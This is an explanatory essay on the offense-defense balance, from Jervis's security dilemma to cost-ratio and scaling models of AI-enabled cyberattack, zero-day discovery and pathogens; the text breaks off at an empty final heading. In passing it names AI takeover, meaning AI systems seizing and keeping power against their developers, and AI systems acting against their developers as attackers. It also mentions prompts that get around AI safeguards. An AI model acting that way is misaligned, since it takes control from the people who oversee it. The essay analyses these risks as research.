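# Why the offense-defense balance is hard to assess across the many catastrophic risks of advanced AI

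## What the offense-defense balance means

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, with armies and territory in mind, to explain why war is more likely in some periods than in others. The term has since spread to cyberattacks, terrorism and biological weapons, and then to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Knowing which side a new technology favors would help people judge how dangerous it is and where protection is worthwhile. This is hard to know for AI because the same systems can help both attackers and defenders, and in several unrelated kinds of attack at once.

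### The security dilemma

George Quester published *Offense and Defense in the International System* in 1977, and a year later Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the theory on which most later writers built. Jervis argued that because no world government enforces agreements between states, each state must protect itself, and many of the steps that make it safer make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open before the First World War could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw a weapon aimed at them and often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy. Both countries could feel threatened even if neither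 wanted a war.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and on whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Offense has the advantage, in his sense, when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Waiting is then dangerous, so even states that only want to keep what they have must act like aggressors. When defense has the advantage, a state can make itself much more secure while making its neighbors only slightly less secure.

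Europe in 1914 was his main illustration. Later scholars kept returning to it, and the collection *Offense, Defense, and War* has a whole part on the First World War. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century had persuaded statesmen that attacking was worthwhile. They expected the next war to be short and cheap, recruited allies in advance and reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. Army planners on both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization and keep the lead permanently. Admirals instead prepared for defense, because submarines, mines and coastal guns made a naval assault hopeless. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave defenders on land an overwhelming advantage.

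So the generals had misjudged the balance, and their mistake helped bring on the war. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) concluded from case studies of ancient China, and of Europe and the United States since 1789, that beliefs about the balance affect the risk of war even more than the real balance does, and that people imagine an advantage for the offense more often than one exists. Overestimating defense can also be dangerous. After 1918, Britain and France expected defense to keep dominating and adopted a relaxed military posture, while Germany put money and attention into finding a way around the stalemate.

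### The cost ratio

Jervis had already asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces fit for attack. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones turned this question into a definition of the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that an attacker needs for victory. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes his example, in which a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in its defense, so the balance is 3:1. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) uses almost the same measure, the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Because this version refers to the defender's actual forces,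 it allows that the ratio may change as the defender spends more.

A cost ratio of 3:1 favors defense, and a ratio of 1:1 favors neither side. A ratio of 1:2 favors offense, because the attacker can overcome $1 million of defenses with $500,000. Not all authors write the ratio in the same order. Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's investment by the attacker's, so a larger number means an easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third.

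The term "offense-dominant" is used in two senses. In the strict sense, a conflict is offense-dominant when the attacker gets more effect than the defender from the same resources, which means the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's is below 1:1. Van Evera thought conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he called a period offense-dominant whenever conquest was easier than usual. He would count a fall in the ratio from 3:1 to 1.5:1 as offense dominance, although the attacker would still have to outspend the defender by 50%.

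The ratio also shows why Jervis expected arms races to die down when defense has the advantage. He argued that each increase in arms would then be smaller than the one that provoked it. Suppose the ratio is 3:1 and one state adds $3 million of arms. Its neighbor can restore its own security with $1 million of defense. If the first state finds even that threatening, it needs only about $330,000 to offset it, and each further reaction is a third of the one before. The additions total $4.5 million, and the race stops. At 1:2, the neighbor needs $6 million to answer the same $3 million, the first state then needs $12 million, and spending grows without limit. Jervis made the argument without numbers. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that every weapon can be used to attack and that each side wants to restore exactly its former level of safety.

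### Strength, surprise and the look of a weapon

A cost ratio measures how effective each side's spending is, but the outcome of an attack also depends on how much each side has to spend. At 3:1 the defense has the advantage, but an attacker with $30 million will still overrun a defender with $1 million. Van Evera separated the balance from the difference in resources by asking how likely a determined aggressor would be to conquer a target with comparable resources, or, alternatively, how large a resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. A rich state's success in breaking into a small company's computers is weak evidence about the balance in cyberattack, because the state has far more resources.

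The gain from striking first is also distinct from the offense-defense balance, although Jervis treated it as part of the balance. He asked whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to attack or to absorb the other side's blow. Glaser and Kaufmann wanted a separate concept for this, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. Van Evera gives an example in which a surprise attack changes the ratio of forces between two states from two to one in the victim's favor to two to one in the attacker's. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, the reversal hardly matters, because neither state can conquer the other before or after it. If conquest takes an advantage of only 1.5 to one, the surprise attack decides which state survives. Easier conquest therefore raises the reward for moving first, but it doesn't determine how much a surprise attack can shift the forces.

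Political scientists use the term distinguishability for whether an observer can tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one. A state that builds a fortress frightens its neighbors less than one that builds a fleet, because a fortress cannot cross a border. Distinguishability affects how others interpret a military buildup, but it does not determine whether attackers or defenders get more for their money. People often confuse these two questions when they discuss software. An intruder and a repair team can both use a program that finds security flaws, but this does not show which of them gains more from it.

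### The dispute over whether the concept is usable

The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the idea in 1984 and found it too vague to be useful in either theory or history. He had some grounds for this, since Jervis had conceded in the founding article that the definitions were not always clear and that many cases were hard to judge. Jervis had also used one term for both the relative cost of offense and defense and the advantage of striking first. Two historians could therefore agree on every fact about a decade and still disagree about which side had the advantage, because they were asking different questions.

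Van Evera defended the theory by arguing that easy conquest leads to ten causes of war that scholars had treated as independent, including opportunistic expansion, preemptive attack, secrecy, failed negotiations and arms races. He also argued that his case studies supported the theory. But it explains this much because he defined the balance broadly, to include military technology and doctrine, geography, the social structure of states, and alliances. Having to weigh more factors together makes the balance harder to assess before a war, which was part of Levy's complaint. The direction of the effect is also disputed. James Fearon reasoned that easy conquest should make states more careful because it raises the risk of total defeat. Van Evera agreed that the deduction seemed sound but replied that very few leaders in history had argued that way.

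Glaser and Kaufmann argued that critics had exaggerated the problem of measuring the offense-defense balance. They expected their own approach to be criticized too, and the collection listed by the Belfer Center follows their article with a letter by James W. Davis, "Taking Offense at Offense-Defense Theory". Their definition answers the charge of vagueness for one kind of contest, in which one army tries to take land from another and the forces on both sides have a price. It helps less where nobody can say what the forces are or who pays for them. Two decades later, Garfinkel and Dafoe reported that nearly all authors still agree on the informal meaning, the relative ease of attack and defense, but disagree about which kinds of conflict it applies to.

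### From states and territory to AI

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term broadly. They hold that a balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and that it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance. Most of what historians have written about the balance over the centuries concerns European states trying to capture territory, but the same comparison can be made for hackers and network owners, or for biological weapons and the measures that protect people against them. AI is relevant because progress in AI and robotics will in effect increase the number of weapons each side can deploy and the number of software flaws it can discover.

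When the idea is applied outside war, the defender is often someone other than a government with an army and a budget. Against an engineered disease, the defender may be society as a whole, including hospitals, health agencies, vaccine makers and ordinary households. They have separate budgets, and much of what they buy also serves other purposes, so anyone calculating a cost ratio must first decide which spending counts as defense.

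The attacker may be a state, a criminal group, a lone person or an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. Money is a poor measure of what some of these attackers invest. A lone person may have enough money but lack the skill, and it is unclear what an AI system invests in an attack when it runs on someone else's computers. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow investment to mean resources, capabilities or the welfare an actor gives up, and they note that each has drawbacks. Dollars, for example, are easy to count, but connecting them with what the actors care about takes further assumptions.

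Jervis's reasoning about mutual fear and arms races applies to states that compete over military AI, but much less to criminals and their victims. He treats every state as both a possible attacker and a possible defender that chooses which kind of force to buy with its next dollar. A hospital cannot invade the gang that attacks its computers, so the gang has no reason to fear its security budget. In those cases, only the comparison of effort and effect still applies. Because some attacks, such as those on a country's infrastructure, can partly succeed, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected success of an attack from what the attacker and the defender each invest.

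In the debate about AI, a catastrophe is harm to a whole country or to humanity that would take many years to recover from, if recovery were possible at all. The harm could be mass death or people's lasting loss of control over their own affairs. Surveys that ask experts for probabilities need a numerical threshold instead. The scale of harm matters because it determines what an attacker must achieve. Thieves who empty a bank account and saboteurs who want to halt a country's payments for a month both use cyberattacks, but they need different resources and face different defenses.

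A pathway is one distinct route by which advanced AI could contribute to a catastrophe. The main ones are these:

- In a cyberattack on infrastructure, AI systems could find and exploit flaws in the software behind electricity, water, finance or medical care, and the owners could use similar systems to find and repair the flaws first.
- An engineered pandemic could follow if AI gave more people the knowledge to make a dangerous pathogen, while AI might also speed up the detection of outbreaks and the development of vaccines.
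- Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time, could allow a small group to use force on a scale that once took an army, and defenders could field autonomous systems against them.
- Mass persuasion means the use of AI to influence very large numbers of people at low cost, with the aim of subverting a political system or turning a population against itself.
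- In a takeover, AI systems themselves would gain power and keep it against the will of the people who built them, possibly at a time when those people relied on other AI systems for their defense.

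## Why one threat can have several balances

A single pathway, such as cyberattack on infrastructure, can favor the attacker in one case and the defender in another. The cost ratio depends on what the attacker wants, who the two sides are and which outcome the analyst measures, and a change in any of these can change which side the ratio favors.

### The objective

"You don't understand the offense-defense balance", a 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct, uses two invented countries to show how the balance can depend on the attacker's goal. Countryland wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace and must spend three times as much on the attack as Nationplace spends on stopping it, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the ratio could fall to 1:1 even with the same terrain and weapons, because Nationplace has a small population and would have to spread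 its defenders over the whole country. The essay adds that if Nationplace makes the smaller attack only somewhat harder, Countryland may try for the whole country instead.

The balance in cyber conflict also depends on what the attacker wants to do. In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe distinguishes disrupting a computer system or spying on it from degrading how well it works. He argues that American military leaders and policymakers overrate offense because they confuse these aims, and that degradation favors the defender because of the skill it requires. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) used the case of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, and found that the offensive advantage shrinks when attackers target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, she concluded that Stuxnet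 probably cost the offense more than the defense and was relatively ineffective. This is only one case, but it resembles a catastrophic attack on infrastructure more closely than most cybercrime does.

### The attacker and the defender

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts cyber attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who act for a political or social cause), thrill seekers and insiders. The same advance in AI can matter a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another. If AI cut the preparation for an attack from months to days, a state that wanted to black out a city just as its troops crossed the border would gain more than a criminal gang that can strike in any month. Terrorists have sometimes had money but little technical skill, so they would benefit more from an expert AI system than would a state that already employs large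 teams. Insiders need little skill because they already have access.

Defenders differ at least as much. A major bank can pay skilled people to watch its network around the clock, but a small water company cannot. Lohn expects that if AI with expert skills became widely available, small organizations would gain the most, and some might become harder targets than large companies because they have fewer systems to attack. But they would have to use the AI to benefit, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organizations that are slow to modernize, points out that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. Two water companies facing the same gang, with the same defensive software on the market, could have opposite balances if only one of them used it.

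### The outcome

Nobody knows attackers' costs well enough to support the claim, made by some writers, that offense has the advantage in cyberspace because defenders spend more than attackers. In a 2023 report for the research organization RAND, Lohn and his colleagues showed that estimates of the cost of offensive operations vary by a factor of a million. If a defender has spent $1 million, the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is 1:1,000 for an attack that costs $1,000 and 1,000:1 for one that costs $1 billion. Part of this range presumably reflects real differences between operations, in which case there is no typical cost to use in the ratio. Lohn also notes that heavy spending on defense can be a strength, since a large market encourages competition and innovation in defensive products.

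The balance also depends on the chance of success that an attacker wants. Suppose a defender has spent $1 million, and each attempt to break in costs $100,000 and has an independent 10% chance of working. An attacker who accepts a 10% chance makes one attempt, so the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is 1:10. An attacker who wants a 90% chance needs 22 attempts, which cost $2.2 million, so the ratio is 2.2:1. The first ratio favors offense and the second favors defense, even though the defenses are identical. Garfinkel and Dafoe account for this by fixing a threshold of expected success and counting the smallest investment that would let the attacker expect to reach it.

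The balance also looks different when measured by damage. Lohn observes that cyberattacks have caused large financial losses but more modest military effects, citing their limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Slayton compares what an operation is worth to each side, minus what it costs them. An attacker who spends $3 million to defeat $1 million of defenses faces a 3:1 cost ratio that favors defense, but the attack is still profitable if the stolen designs are worth $50 million.

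Political scientists have mostly cared about stability, which also has no simple link to cost. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. As the offensive advantage grows, their welfare first falls and then rises. In this model, when offense has a large advantage, a shift toward defense can leave both states worse off.

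An attacker may also gain coercive power without attacking. Because cyberattack capabilities are relatively cheap to acquire, a small state can threaten the many digital targets of a richer one. Lohn suggests that if AI made offense easy enough, the threat alone could lead defenders to shut down services they could not protect, and losing those services could itself be catastrophic. A count of successful attacks would leave out these effects, as well as everyday burdens on defenders, such as remembering thirty passwords or working in a building with no internet connection.

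### Lohn's review of cyber conflict

Lohn reviewed the literature on whether AI would shift cyber conflict toward offense or defense and consulted several of its prominent authors. He collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, and asked whether progress in AI would make each stronger or weaker. He did not judge whether the arguments were correct or weigh them against each other.

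| Arguments for a defensive advantage | Arguments for an offensive advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defense can be resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can provision local resources | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must penetrate all defenses | Targets are easy to find |
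| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense requires reliability |
| Attack takes time | Defense has more bureaucracy |
| Offense risks escalation | Defense has systematic vulnerabilities |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defense has systemic vulnerabilities |

Arguments in the same row do not correspond to each other. "Local resources" are the computing power, memory and bandwidth that defenders can install in their own networks, where an intruder has to avoid detection. Attackers are called "illegitimate" because almost all attacks other than state espionage are illegal. A systematic vulnerability recurs in many products, for example because programmers copy the same faulty code. A systemic vulnerability is in one component that many systems rely on, so a single failure can spread.

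Lohn then went through 48 further propositions from a forthcoming paper by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis, who founded the theory. They had searched policy documents and academic work for claims about what characterizes cyber conflict, such as the low barriers to entry, the difficulty of identifying an attacker quickly and the ease with which states can use proxies. One proposition is that attackers have the overall advantage. Another is that offense and defense are very similar, which some scholars treat as a reason to give up the idea of a balance. Lohn thinks people exaggerate the similarity. Both sides look for software flaws, but some measures serve only one side, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login for defense or putting flaws into someone's code for offense.

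### How opposed arguments can both be true

"Attackers need only one success" and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" are compatible, because the first is about many campaigns and the second is about the steps within one. Suppose a network has five layers of defense and an attacker has an even chance of getting through each. A single campaign then succeeds about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent campaigns succeeds is about 96%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes only the attacker's advantage when it contrasts attackers who need a single weakness with defenders who must build a perfectly secure system. A single weakness is sometimes enough, as with Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private information from web servers, but more often attackers must also get past other defenses.

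The 96% figure holds only if the campaigns are independent and failures don't set the attacker back. CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, notes that large-scale attacks on a given target, such as those by worms, typically all fail or all succeed. A hundred copies of the same worm are then little more likely to succeed than one. AI agents that changed their approach after each failure would have a better chance. In *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), an op-ed for *The National Interest*, Lohn warned that layered defense was breaking down against adaptive attackers who operate at scale. Failed attempts can still expose an attacker's methods and equipment, and an attacker who wants to stay inside a network must break in again each time the defender finds and expels them.

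Defenders also outnumber attackers and share what they learn. When one company discovers a new attack, an antivirus update can protect many others. This improves the average defense, but an extortion gang can search hundreds of hospitals for one that has not installed the update. Soldiers who need the door locks of one particular building to open cannot choose an easier target, so the defender's advantage from sharing counts for more.

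Time also constrains some attackers more than others. A criminal group can usually wait until a new flaw appears or a company is short of staff, but a military cyber unit may have to prepare for months and be ready on the day of an invasion. Some analysts think that Russia's cyber forces achieved little in 2022 because their commanders gave them too little time to prepare.

### What different levels of AI would change

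Lohn considered four levels of AI progress. At the "status quo" when he wrote, AI helps human experts work faster but makes too many mistakes to act alone. "Reliable and independent" AI can work without step-by-step supervision. "Expert" AI equals the best humans, including at rare tasks that take creativity. At "hard limits", AI surpasses every human but cannot do what is mathematically impossible, such as guessing a random password faster than its computing power allows or directly breaking software proved secure. He excluded a fifth level, at which AI would overcome even these limits.

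Lohn also distinguished between a world where a few companies control access to the best systems, one where they provide access but have little control over how people use them, and one where anyone can get them. He then considered how AI's possible strengths, such as speed and access to expertise, and its weaknesses, such as a tendency to make errors confidently, would affect each argument.

The side that AI favors can change more than once as AI improves. In one sequence that Lohn considers possible, reliable AI first helps defenders fix known weaknesses, while attackers with similar AI struggle. Expert AI then gives attackers an advantage because they can find new weaknesses even in well-maintained systems. Finally, superhuman AI helps defenders build software that even superhuman attackers find difficult to break. Two people who disagree about which side AI favors may have different levels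 of AI capability in mind.

Lohn ended with 44 expected effects in five groups:

- Eleven are changes to the digital environment, such as more code to protect and the loss of manual controls that people could fall back on after an attack.
- Ten concern the hardening of systems, for example by repairing insecure code and testing updates before companies install them.
- Eight concern the conduct of attacks. One is that attackers inside a victim's network may have to make do with less capable AI than the defender, since heavy computing or large data transfers would give them away.
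- Four concern incentives and opportunities, including lower barriers to entry and the use of AI to make an attack look like someone else's work.
- Eleven are strategic effects on conflict and crisis, such as pressure to use a flaw before the other side repairs it.

Seven of the 44 could either increase or reduce risk. For example, AI may write code that is more secure or less secure, and it may improve or worsen decisions in a crisis.

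Lohn concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense. People can measure the benefit in too many ways, including cost, destruction, coercion and the transfer of information, and AI will affect too many parts of cyber conflict in opposite directions. He calls his assessments preliminary. His method also made a single answer unlikely, because he listed effects without weighting them, and such a list cannot show which side gains overall. A few large effects could outweigh the rest, but weighting the effects would require first choosing an attacker, a defender and an outcome, and each choice could give a different total.

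Caleb Withers's report for the think tank CNAS, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), is more definite. Withers finds that AI has so far benefited defenders by letting them respond to new threats at scale, but warns that increasingly autonomous systems could tip the balance toward attackers. In Lohn's possible sequence, greater autonomy helps defenders first. Which view is right depends partly on whether defenders will install the defenses that new systems make possible, and a bank and a small hospital are likely to differ on that too.

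### Pairs of rivals and whole systems

Slayton argues that the cyber balance can be assessed only for specific organizational skills and technologies, and she defines it for a pair of opponents. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this a dyadic balance and give England and France as an example of a pair. A systemic balance describes how easy attack and defense are for a typical or idealized pair within a whole set of actors, such as the states of nineteenth-century Europe. This is reasonable when the actors resemble each other, as those states did in many ways. A typical pair is much harder to identify in cyber conflict, where the attacker may be an intelligence service or a teenager and the defender a ministry or a dental practice.

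Even two rivals have two balances if either of them might attack. In the example from The Course Correct, Countryland faces a ratio of 3:1 when it attacks Nationplace. When Nationplace attacks Countryland, which is geographically exposed, the ratio is 1:6. The essay multiplies the two to get what it calls the compound balance, a measure that it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann:

3:1 × 1:6 = 3/6 = 1:2

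The result is below 1:1, and the essay concludes that both countries have a structural incentive to attack, even though the ratio for Countryland's own attack favors defense. According to the essay, Countryland must spend three times as much on attack as Nationplace spends on defense, but six times as much on defense as Nationplace spends on attack. Defense is therefore twice as expensive for Countryland as attack.

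This last step assumes that Nationplace spends the same amount on defense in the first conflict as on attack in the second. That does not follow from the ratios, because both columns below, in millions of dollars, fit 3:1 and 1:6 exactly.

| | Equal spending by Nationplace | Unequal spending by Nationplace |
|---|---|---|
| Countryland attacks | 3 | 30 |
| Nationplace defends | 1 | 10 |
| Nationplace attacks | 1 | 1 |
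| Countryland defends | 6 | 6 |

With equal spending, attack costs Countryland half as much as defense, as the essay says, but Nationplace pays the same for either, so it has no cost reason to prefer attack. With unequal spending, attack costs Countryland five times as much as defense, while it costs Nationplace a tenth as much. The compound balance is 1:2 in both cases.

The two ratios can be multiplied without comparing the conflicts, since each ratio is a pure number, but interpreting the product requires a comparison. If all four amounts are in the same currency, a compound balance below 1:1 means that at least one country can attack for less than it would need to defend itself, but it doesn't show which one or whether both can. Cost is only part of the incentive to attack, because half of Nationplace may be worth more or less than half of Countryland, and the same tanks may serve for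 attack and defense. The essay leaves the question of who attacks first to game theory and context.

The compound balance is still a useful warning that a country can improve its defenses and remain in a dangerous relationship. If Countryland fortified its border until Nationplace's attack faced 1:1 instead of 1:6, its compound balance with Nationplace would rise to 3:1. But in the essay's example, a third country, Stateground, has biological weapons and has not attacked only because it fears the disease would return to its own people. Countryland's fortified border would reduce that fear and make an attack by Stateground more likely. If the compound balance with Stateground fell to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two compound balances (the square root of their product) would be about 1:4. Countryland would be safer from Nationplace, but the system as a whole would have moved toward offense.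 The essay offers this average only as one possibility, and it is even harder to justify a rule for combining balances across different pathways.

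## How spending and delay change the balance

An offense-defense balance that favors attackers today may favor defenders after both sides invest more, and the reverse can also happen. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this effect of investment scaling. The essay about Countryland and Nationplace leaves scaling out by giving each conflict a single ratio, however much the two countries spend. Scaling matters for AI because better tools can have much the same effect as bigger budgets. The balance also depends on timing, since one side may get a new capability first or put it to use faster.

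### Why the ratio is not a constant

If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, Lynn-Jones's definition implies that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of a wall to show why this may be wrong. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a defender who pays for the whole wall gets much more than twice the protection. France had not extended the Maginot Line, its eastern fortifications, along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France left the gap, so Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defense would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

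To describe such changes, they write the contest success function as F(A,D), the success that an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success can mean the area of land taken, the number of flaws found, or simply victory or defeat. They then measure the balance in two ways:

- The ratio-for-success is their inverted cost ratio for a chosen level of expected success, S*. In symbols it is D / min{A : F(A,D) = S*}, where the minimum is the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect S*.
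- Success-from-a-ratio fixes the amount that the defender invests for each dollar of the attacker's, R*, and gives the attacker's expected success, F(D/R*, D).

For both metrics, a larger number means an easier attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it offensive scaling when a metric rises with D and defensive scaling when it falls. In the two conflicts they modeled, ground invasion and the search for software flaws, the metric first rises and then falls as D grows.

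### Gaps and saturation

In the invasion model, two armies meet along a front. Suppose the attacker can strike at ten points, each with room for one division per side, and loses two soldiers for every defender in its way. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. If each side has two divisions, the defender has a fifth of a division at every point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses two fifths of each, and gets 1.2 divisions through.

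In total, 0.8 of a division would get through whether each side had one division or four. With five each, the defender has half a division at every point, which is enough to use up a full attacking division. Even a larger attacking army would then fail, because it could not fit more than one division at any point.

The model leaves out a lot, including reinforcements during a battle. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed its assumptions and still found the same mechanism. A much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also shows the attacker's advantage rising and then falling as both forces grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies kept the Germans unsure where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops along the coast. The Germans could have held each likely landing site more comfortably if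 both sides had had far larger forces, while the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both forces had been far smaller.

The software model works in the same way. An attacker looks for zero days, which are flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about, while the defender looks for flaws to repair. If the system has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

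F(A,D) = A × (N − D) / N

The formula applies until one side has found all N flaws. If there are ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side invests one unit, 2.5 when each invests five, 0.9 when each invests nine and none when each invests ten. When both invest little, they find different flaws by chance, and the attacker can exploit those the defender missed. As both invest more, the defender finds so many flaws that few are left to exploit.

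The ratio of attacker to defender costs depends on how much the defender spends. If the defender has invested D units, an attacker who wants one zero day must invest 10/(10 − D) units. The ratio is therefore about 1.1:1 when the defender has invested one unit, 1:2.5 at five units, and 1.1:1 again at nine. Beyond nine units, the defender leaves less than one flaw on average, and no attacker can expect a zero day however much it invests. An analyst who measured this balance at five units would call software strongly offense-dominant, but that conclusion would be wrong once the defender had invested nine.

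Real defenders may have spent a long time near the low end of effort. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so searching for flaws does little to protect anyone. The model gives the same result when effort is low, because a defender who has found 1% of the flaws has removed only about 1% of those an attacker holds. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defense institute RUSI, cites RAND research that found zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. If defenders had found most of their flaws, that time would have been much shorter.

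### The conditions for a reversal

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the common pattern with a general model. The attack surface is the set of points at which an attack could succeed, such as stretches of a border or flaws in a program, and each side invests to cover some of them. Four conditions together are sufficient for growth to help the attacker first and the defender later, although the pattern can also occur without them:

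- A defender who covers a point fully defeats the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and success at a single point is enough to matter.

They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. Their example is a warship that relies on interceptor missiles. Suppose A missiles attack the ship and it has D interceptors. If each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). When P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten, so growth on both sides helps the attacker as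 long as the numbers stay equal. Using two interceptors for each of the 100 missiles would cut the ten hits to two, but the defender would have to buy twice as many missiles as the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think it unlikely that a ship could launch enough interceptors to form a wall around itself, because it can carry only so many, and they would get in each other's way and could destroy one another. They find a wall of drones more plausible, though far from certain, because a swarm of drones can hover, coordinate its movements and take on several attackers in turn.

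The model also applies only to growth in things that both sides already have. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish this quantitative change from qualitative change. The first dreadnought battleships were a new kind of force, whereas the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was growth in an existing one. New kinds of force are harder to forecast, partly because both sides discover the right tactics by trial and error. The model therefore gives some guidance if AI helps everyone find more flaws of familiar types, but the old curve may not apply if AI makes a new type of attack possible.

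### A system with ten flaws

The software model counts the zero days that an attacker can expect to hold, but a single one may be enough for a catastrophic attack. Suppose that a system has ten flaws and that each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. For any one flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw that the defender missed is therefore:

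1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Share of flaws each side finds (p) | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

As both sides find more flaws, the attacker's chance of success rises and then falls, just as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but the improvement for the defender comes late. The attacker is as likely to succeed when both sides find 90% of the flaws as when both find 10%. For that chance to drop below 1%, both sides would have to find about 99.9% of them.

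Larger systems are even harder to defend. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker could expect to have about ten that the defender missed. Ten is a small number for real software, since Mozilla reports in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that a first evaluation with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

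The example assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful, that the two sides are equally capable and search independently, and that the defender repairs whatever it finds at once. Assuming independence probably overstates the attacker's chances. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that highly optimized tools may find the same flaws more often than people do. This would help the defender, because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero day. If this overlap cut the chance that only the attacker finds a given flaw from 25% to 10%, the attacker's overall chance at p = 0.5 would fall from 94% to 65%.

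The number of flaws is also fixed in the example. Mozilla claims that the defects in its software are finite and that developers will be able to find them all. But it warns in a footnote that AI may produce code too complex for people to understand, in which case the complexity of bugs could grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* likewise calls the number of vulnerabilities finite only for a fixed system.

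Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around safeguards. They proved that if the set of possible attacks is finite, the defender will eventually cover all of them, provided that testing always has some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack, that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them. With a minimum chance of 10% per round, 70 rounds are enough to cover ten possible attacks with 99% certainty. If the set grows without end, the defender can still deal with each particular attack eventually, but there may always be another not yet covered.

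A defender who found every flaw in its software would still have to deal with other ways into its network, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Those are two of the four routes by which most incidents at large organizations began in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

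The example fails for pathogens because it assumes that defenders are protected once they discover a threat. A software company can fix a flaw it discovers, but when a health agency learns of a dangerous pathogen, someone still has to develop a vaccine, produce it and get it to the people who need it. Defenders also have no short, fixed list of possible pathogens to work through. The first two of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions are therefore in doubt for pathogens, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left such attacks for future work. Measures that protect against many pathogens at once would avoid the need to predict each one, but people would still need to have them when an outbreak begins.

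### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

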